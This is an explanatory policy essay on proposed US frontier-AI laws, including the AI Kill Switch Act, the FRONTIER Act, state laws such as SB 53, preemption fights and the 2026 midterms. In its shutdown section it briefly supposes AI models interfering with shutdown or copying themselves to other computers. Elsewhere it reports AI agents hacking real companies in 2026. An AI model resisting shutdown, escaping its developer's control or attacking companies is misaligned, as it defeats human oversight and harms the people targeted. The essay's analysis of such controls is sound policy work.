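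Even people who distrust the government have a reason to support a written law, because it can stop officials from relying on older powers. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would conflict with the Kill Switch Act when an incident covered by that act also posed such a risk, so Congress would have to reconcile the two bills before passing both.

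### Mistakes, and models that can't be stopped

Even an honest official could order a suspension that costs more than it saves. Suppose that suspending a model for 45 days costs its developer and customers $3 billion. If the model might cause $1 trillion in damage, the suspension is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 0.3%. But if the model could cause at most $1 billion in property damage, which is about the FRONTIER Act's minimum, the suspension isn't worthwhile even if the damage is certain. Restricting one dangerous use would often be better, and both bills allow it.

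Customers may depend on an AI model for urgent work. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of keeping businesses running after a shutdown order. The Kill Switch Act directs the secretary to consider moving essential services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. But if the earlier version has the same flaw, a hospital or bank may have nothing safe to switch to.

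Stopping a model on its developer's own servers should be easy, as long as the model can't interfere. The Kill Switch Act doesn't itself require companies to practise shutting a model down, so the first full test of a switch might come in an emergency. An order to a developer can't stop copies that thieves have taken or that the public has downloaded. If a model has copied itself to other computers, officials would first have to find those copies. A stop power therefore works best before copies leave the developer's servers, but that is also when officials have the least evidence for using it.

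Fines might not be enough to make the largest companies obey. The Kill Switch Act's maximum fine of $20 million is about 15% of one day's revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. The threat of prison in the FRONTIER Act is likely to matter more to the executive deciding whether to comply.

### How the measures score

No one has surveyed experts on these exact measures, so the scores below are judgements based on the arguments above and the positions people have taken.

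| Measure | Expert agreement | Political agreement | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on advanced chips | Low: even the AI Futures staff disagree | High: leaders of both parties in the House support new limits | Low: may speed up China's chip industry and make a deal harder |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Low to medium: Marsh is more hopeful but unsure | High in Congress, though the final bill is softer on repairs to existing machines | Low: similar drawbacks, probably later |
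| Location verification | Medium: Muehlhauser and Marsh favour forms of it, while Cowen fears surveillance | High, through the Chip Security Act | Medium: helps to enforce either controls or a deal, but may push buyers towards Chinese chips |
| Chip registry | Medium: Muehlhauser and Marsh support chip tracking | Unclear: not one of the three chip bills | Fairly high if it only collects information |
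| Inference-only retrofits | Unclear: few people have examined them | Unclear | Fairly high for research; lower for compulsory use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Medium: several safety groups support it, while Thierer objects | Medium: sponsors from both parties, but no committee vote | Low to medium: broad triggers and no expiry date |
| FRONTIER Act emergency orders | Medium: 92% in the 2023 survey wanted companies to pause if a model proved dangerous enough, but it didn't ask about government orders | Medium: support from both parties, but an unfinished rewrite | Medium: orders expire, but the secretary could still misuse them |

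Export controls have the widest gap between political support and expert agreement. Powers to stop AI systems have support in both parties too, but Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown, and both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Lieu has told reporters that Congress could pass his bill before then. Crowell & Moring expects him to keep pushing for it in the new Congress, where he will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats.

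Location verification has strong political support and could be useful whether or not America and China reach a deal. But members normally vote on the final defence package as a whole, so one who wants location checks but doubts a sales ban is wise will probably have to accept or reject both, along with the rest of the year's defence policy.

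## Whether modest laws help or block stronger ones

A legislator deciding whether to accept a weak or flawed bill also has to consider how it will affect the next one. Some people who want strong AI laws think a modest law helps stronger ones follow, because officials hire staff, collect reports and get used to dealing with AI companies, and a later legislature can give them more power. Others think a modest law blocks stronger ones, because voters and politicians feel they have dealt with the problem, companies defend the law as a settled compromise, and advocates have used up favours they needed for something better.

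If modest laws lead to stronger ones, we would expect later bills to reuse their text and add to it, and the offices they create to outlast the politicians who set them up. If modest laws block stronger ones, we would expect legislators to cite the existing law as a reason to do no more, and companies to do only the minimum it requires.

The harm from a modest law blocking a stronger one depends on how much better the stronger law would be. Suppose a modest law would cut the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point and a strong one by five points, and the strong law has a 20% chance of passing if nothing passes before it. Holding out for the strong law would then cut the risk by one point on average (0.2 × 5). Passing the modest law first is better unless it lowers the strong law's chance below about 11%.

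For someone who thinks the modest law would achieve 0.1 points and a ban 20, the modest law is a mistake if it lowers the chance of a ban from 20% to below 19.6%. So supporters of a ban can reasonably refuse a compromise that other advocates would accept, even if both groups make the same political predictions.

### California after the veto

California tried the stronger version first. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener wrote in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that carried an unreasonable risk of enabling a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He asked for more evidence and objected that a bill aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", an objection people usually make to weak laws.

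A year later he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53. Some of what Wiener had given up has since come back, mostly outside California:

| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Write and follow a safety plan | Kept | New York and Illinois have similar duties |
| Yearly independent audits | Dropped | Illinois requires audits; the FRONTIER Act would too |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours in New York's law and in the FRONTIER Act |
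| Ability to shut a model down | Dropped | The AI Kill Switch Act would require it |
| Reasonable care to prevent disasters, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | Dropped | US senators have discussed a "duty of care" |

The last row refers to talks in September 2026. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators debated letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

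*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) provides more direct evidence for the stepping-stone view. Bullock found that the drafters of the federal Great American AI Act copied some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. New York and Illinois had already adopted substantially the same provisions.

But only the audits and the shorter deadline have returned in enacted laws. SB 1047's central provision, a ban on releasing models that are too risky, still exists only in proposals. Stronger bills might also have appeared without SB 53, because AI models became much better at hacking in 2026 and some attacked real companies. And SB 1047 never became law, so its influence suggests that an ambitious bill can prepare the way for later ones even if it fails.

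SB 53 also provides some evidence for the ceiling view. Bullock writes that a company can comply by publishing a document that covers the required headings and says very little. He gives the example of xAI, which describes its practices only in "cursory and general terms" in its safety framework, even though its founder, Elon Musk, often talks about existential risk. California has no realistic way to demand more. The federal draft would fix this by letting officials set a minimum quality for such documents. Its drafters could see the need partly because SB 53 had been tried.

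Bullock is less hopeful about audits in Illinois. Auditors there will have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the law doesn't give any state office explicit authority to write more detailed rules. He expects auditors to compete over who causes their clients the least trouble. If so, Illinois would have an audit law but wouldn't gain much experience of running good audits.

His case for a modest federal law depends on the government gaining that experience. If AI creates a national security emergency in the next ten years, or even the next two, he expects the federal government will have to regulate it heavily. A government can't build the necessary expertise in a few months, so he wants it to start with something easier. This argument supports laws that create a competent office more than laws that only require companies to publish information.

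### Biden's order and the Republicans

President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers to report safety test results, lasted only until Donald Trump returned to office. But the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up soon after the order, survived the change of president, as the stepping-stone view predicts. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI, and its staff still test models.

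The order may also have done political damage. One reader of Jason Green-Lowe's essays argued in 2025 that AI safety advocates had taken their ideas to the Biden administration because it was in power, and that when it adopted some of them, that was enough to create lasting Republican opposition to a fairly neutral subject. Another reader thought Republicans opposed whatever Biden had supported, but only weakly, and pointed to Republicans in Congress who were interested in protecting AI whistleblowers.

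Green-Lowe mostly agreed with the second reader. The Republican staff he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to hear the new administration's position. He still considered the executive order careless. He had advised advocates to insist on co-sponsors from both parties, which an order can't have. In his view, the order reduced the risk only slightly and made it harder to pass the laws that should have followed.

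In reply, a reader said that many people had expected Congress not to act soon, which made an executive order attractive if time was short. The reader added that the order had drawn attention to safety tests and made regulating AI training a normal subject for debate.

Events in 2026 suggest that Republican opposition was less lasting than the first reader feared. Bullock writes that senior Trump officials talked about considering compulsory licences for frontier models after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had unprecedented hacking abilities. Biden's order did not go that far. The administration settled for voluntary tests, but some Republicans in Congress now sponsor binding rules. Nobody can tell whether they would have done so earlier if Biden had waited for Congress.

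### The price of a federal law

Technology companies and many Republicans mainly want preemption of state laws in return for federal safety duties. Companies say that one national rule would be cheaper to follow and would help AI spread. CCIA, a technology trade group, estimates that it would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from companies adopting AI faster, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

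Supporters of preemption first tried to get it without offering much in return. The freeze on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill would have replaced them with "essentially nothing", as Bullock puts it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, forced the vote that removed the freeze from the bill. Ted Cruz, who had proposed it, was still interested in a freeze that autumn, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were circulating new text in November, but that attempt also failed.

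The administration then tried to act without Congress, starting with Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy that would treat existing federal rules as displacing laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

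Meanwhile, the offer to the states improved:

| Proposal | What states would lose | What the federal government would add |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws specifically about AI, for ten years | Almost nothing |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" how developers build AI models, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports and audits, also for three years |
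| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The power to impose new duties on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports | Similar duties, plus emergency orders |
| Rep. Lori Trahan's rewrite, November 2026 | Only rules in those areas that are less protective than the federal ones | Similar duties, with more incident reporting |

The existing state laws probably helped bring this about. Without them, companies would have little reason to accept federal audits in exchange for preemption. In that sense SB 53 was a step toward stronger laws, even if it achieves very little by itself.

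But preemption can turn a measure that almost everyone accepts into one that many people oppose. Few people object to requiring developers to report serious incidents. But the June draft, which included that requirement, would also have preempted a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on marking AI-generated content, Trahan's office told Saxena. A legislator who cares about artists or fake videos would have had to give up protections they value in return for reports about a danger that may not worry them.

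The draft also left unclear how much the states would lose. The phrase "specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption law, so Bullock could not predict how courts would read it. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states shared this worry, warning that the technology industry would "weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast. Bullock thinks an overwhelming majority of safety advocates would have supported the draft or stayed neutral if it had clearly displaced only the state laws on frontier safety.

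One of them was Doug Fiefia, the Republican whose Utah bill died after the White House opposed it. According to Keith, he told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The history of state frontier AI laws supports his point. California's legislature received SB 1047 in February 2024, and by mid-2026 three states had passed frontier AI laws. A three-year freeze that began in 2024 would have prevented all of them.

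The July bill's narrower wording addresses part of the complaint. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would not preempt general laws, laws that protect minors or rules about how people use AI. The official summary includes no end date for the preemption, though, so states might lose less of their authority but lose it for longer.

### Who decides which law is stricter?

Trahan's rewrite would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, which should remove most of the risk that they limit stronger state laws. A court would still have to compare laws that differ in several ways. Suppose the federal law gives developers 72 hours to report any loss of control, while a state gives them 24 hours but covers only incidents that injure someone. The state's law sets a stricter deadline but is looser about which incidents count. Congress could avoid some lawsuits by telling courts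 to compare each duty separately, or by naming an official to decide.

A floor also gives companies much less of what they wanted, since they would still have to follow stricter rules in some states. Alan Butler of EPIC suggested to Keith's panel that Congress match the strongest state protections. Companies would then have something close to one standard, because few states would have a reason to go further. But Congress would find it harder to pass the strictest version of each rule than an average one.

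Anthropic supports regulation but also wants some preemption of state laws. It wrote in June 2026 that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". By October it was showing members of Congress a draft bill that would override certain state laws, including California's, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The two positions are consistent if the draft counts as a strong law. The draft would require tests and independent evaluations and let a federal judge suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request. Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, so supporters of that act could see Anthropic's draft as a ceiling on regulation.

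### Congress after the election

In January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They will still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. If Trump vetoes a bill and everyone votes, they will need at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override the veto. A strong bill that only Democrats like therefore can't become law before 2029 unless Trump signs it and some Republican senators vote to end debate.

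The last serious attempt at a bipartisan Senate bill lasted only weeks in public view. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating with Cruz and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune. On 10 September 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later they were disagreeing over how far it should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026).

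*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes a debate among the negotiators over whether to make companies responsible for designing safe products, with a role for federal courts. By 29 September the talks had stalled. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. WFTV reports that in November he said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the new Congress.

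Democrats have also written bills without Republicans. Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead with her version of the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's support. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by two Democrats and a Republican, could help keep the parties talking.

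None of the three speakers on Keith's December panel predicted a comprehensive law soon. Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass one within 12 months, and Butler didn't expect a president to sign one in that time. Matt Schruers of CCIA expected some federal movement but doubted it would be comprehensive.

### What it costs to sponsor a law

The midterm elections give some evidence on whether modest laws use up political capital. Two networks of campaign groups took opposite sides on AI regulation. Public First, which wants stricter rules and whose funders include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules and whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

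Ten of Public First's 17 candidates for Congress won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48 (two of its races are still undecided). The gap overstates the victory for lighter rules, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. The candidates it supported didn't always agree with it either. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, who came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

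Alex Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act, is the clearest case of a legislator who suffered politically for a modest law. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him in a Democratic primary for Congress in June, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. Other state legislators might conclude that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble. But the attack also mobilised safety advocates, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees objected.

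Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October the AI groups were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI Act, both won seats in the House. They can bring what they learned from their state laws to Congress, which is another way a state law can be a stepping stone. Rutinel also saw Colorado replace his law with a weaker one.

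The election may also have tied AI safety more closely to one party, which is the problem Green-Lowe's reader saw in Biden's order. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, describes Democrats who won by campaigning against the AI industry and its donors. Republicans whose colleagues just lost to these Democrats may not want to help them pass a law. But Republicans also have voters who distrust AI, and they could support a bill to stop losing elections over the issue.

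### Bills written before a crisis

Green-Lowe's group, the Center for AI Policy, wrote and promoted its legislation mainly so that Congress would have something to use in a crisis. The group also asked for immediate votes, but Green-Lowe wasn't especially optimistic about getting them. He thought advocates should accept a refusal from legislators, because going around them would backfire.

The hacking incidents of summer 2026 tested this approach. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published their draft in June, so they could introduce a revised safety bill in July, the same week the public learned about the attack by OpenAI's agents. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, cited the attack in arguing for the bill, calling it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a release from Trahan's office.

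Having a bill ready wasn't enough to get a House vote. Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked the speaker in September to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards, but the House hadn't voted on the bill by early December. The attack gave members a reason to act, but whether to preempt state laws was still the main dispute. Advocates who want a law ready for the next crisis may need to settle both the safety duties and the preemption terms beforehand.

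A government with no suitable law may still act in a crisis, and do it badly. On 12 June the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone. Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA. Bullock leaves open whether the danger justified this, but he objects that officials were caught by surprise and used powers not designed for AI. The company had no proper way to contest the decision.

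Bills written in a hurry contain mistakes, such as the testing exclusion in the AI Kill Switch Act and the first definition of superintelligence in the Sanders-Casar ban. Congress had time to notice them because it wasn't about to pass either bill. After a disaster that killed thousands of people, it might pass the first draft it received.

A bill that has gone through hearings before a crisis is less likely to contain such mistakes, but it may address the wrong danger. A bill designed for AI agents that hack would do little about a biological virus made with a model's help. Congress could limit the damage from a bad guess by having an emergency law expire after perhaps 18 months and requiring an investigation of the incident before any renewal, though a good law might then lapse once people had stopped worrying.

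### How far these cases can settle the question

The cases weakly support the stepping-stone view. Suppose someone is undecided between the two views. They think stronger proposals would follow a modest law 70% of the time if it were a stepping stone, and 50% of the time if it were a ceiling, since alarming incidents could produce such proposals anyway. One case of stronger proposals should then raise their confidence in the stepping-stone view from 50% to 58%, and three independent cases should raise it to 73%.

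California, New York and Illinois together may provide little more evidence than a single case, because their legislators copied one another and the same AI models and incidents alarmed all of them. Colorado is evidence in the other direction, since its legislature weakened an ambitious law after two years, but that law covered other kinds of AI harm and companies would have fought it for different reasons.

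The ceiling view has also hardly been tested. SB 53 is still new, and a ceiling would only be visible when a legislature refused to go further because it already had a law. If Congress passed one of the federal proposals, that could provide a much better test. Researchers could compare what states attempted before and after it passed, and see whether companies used it to oppose stricter laws in court.

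Advocates have to choose before those results exist, and a bill's wording can matter more than which view is right in general. Even if most modest laws lead to stronger ones, a law that blocks stricter state rules can prevent improvements. A weak law is easier to strengthen later if it lets those rules stand and pays for staff who can check what companies report.
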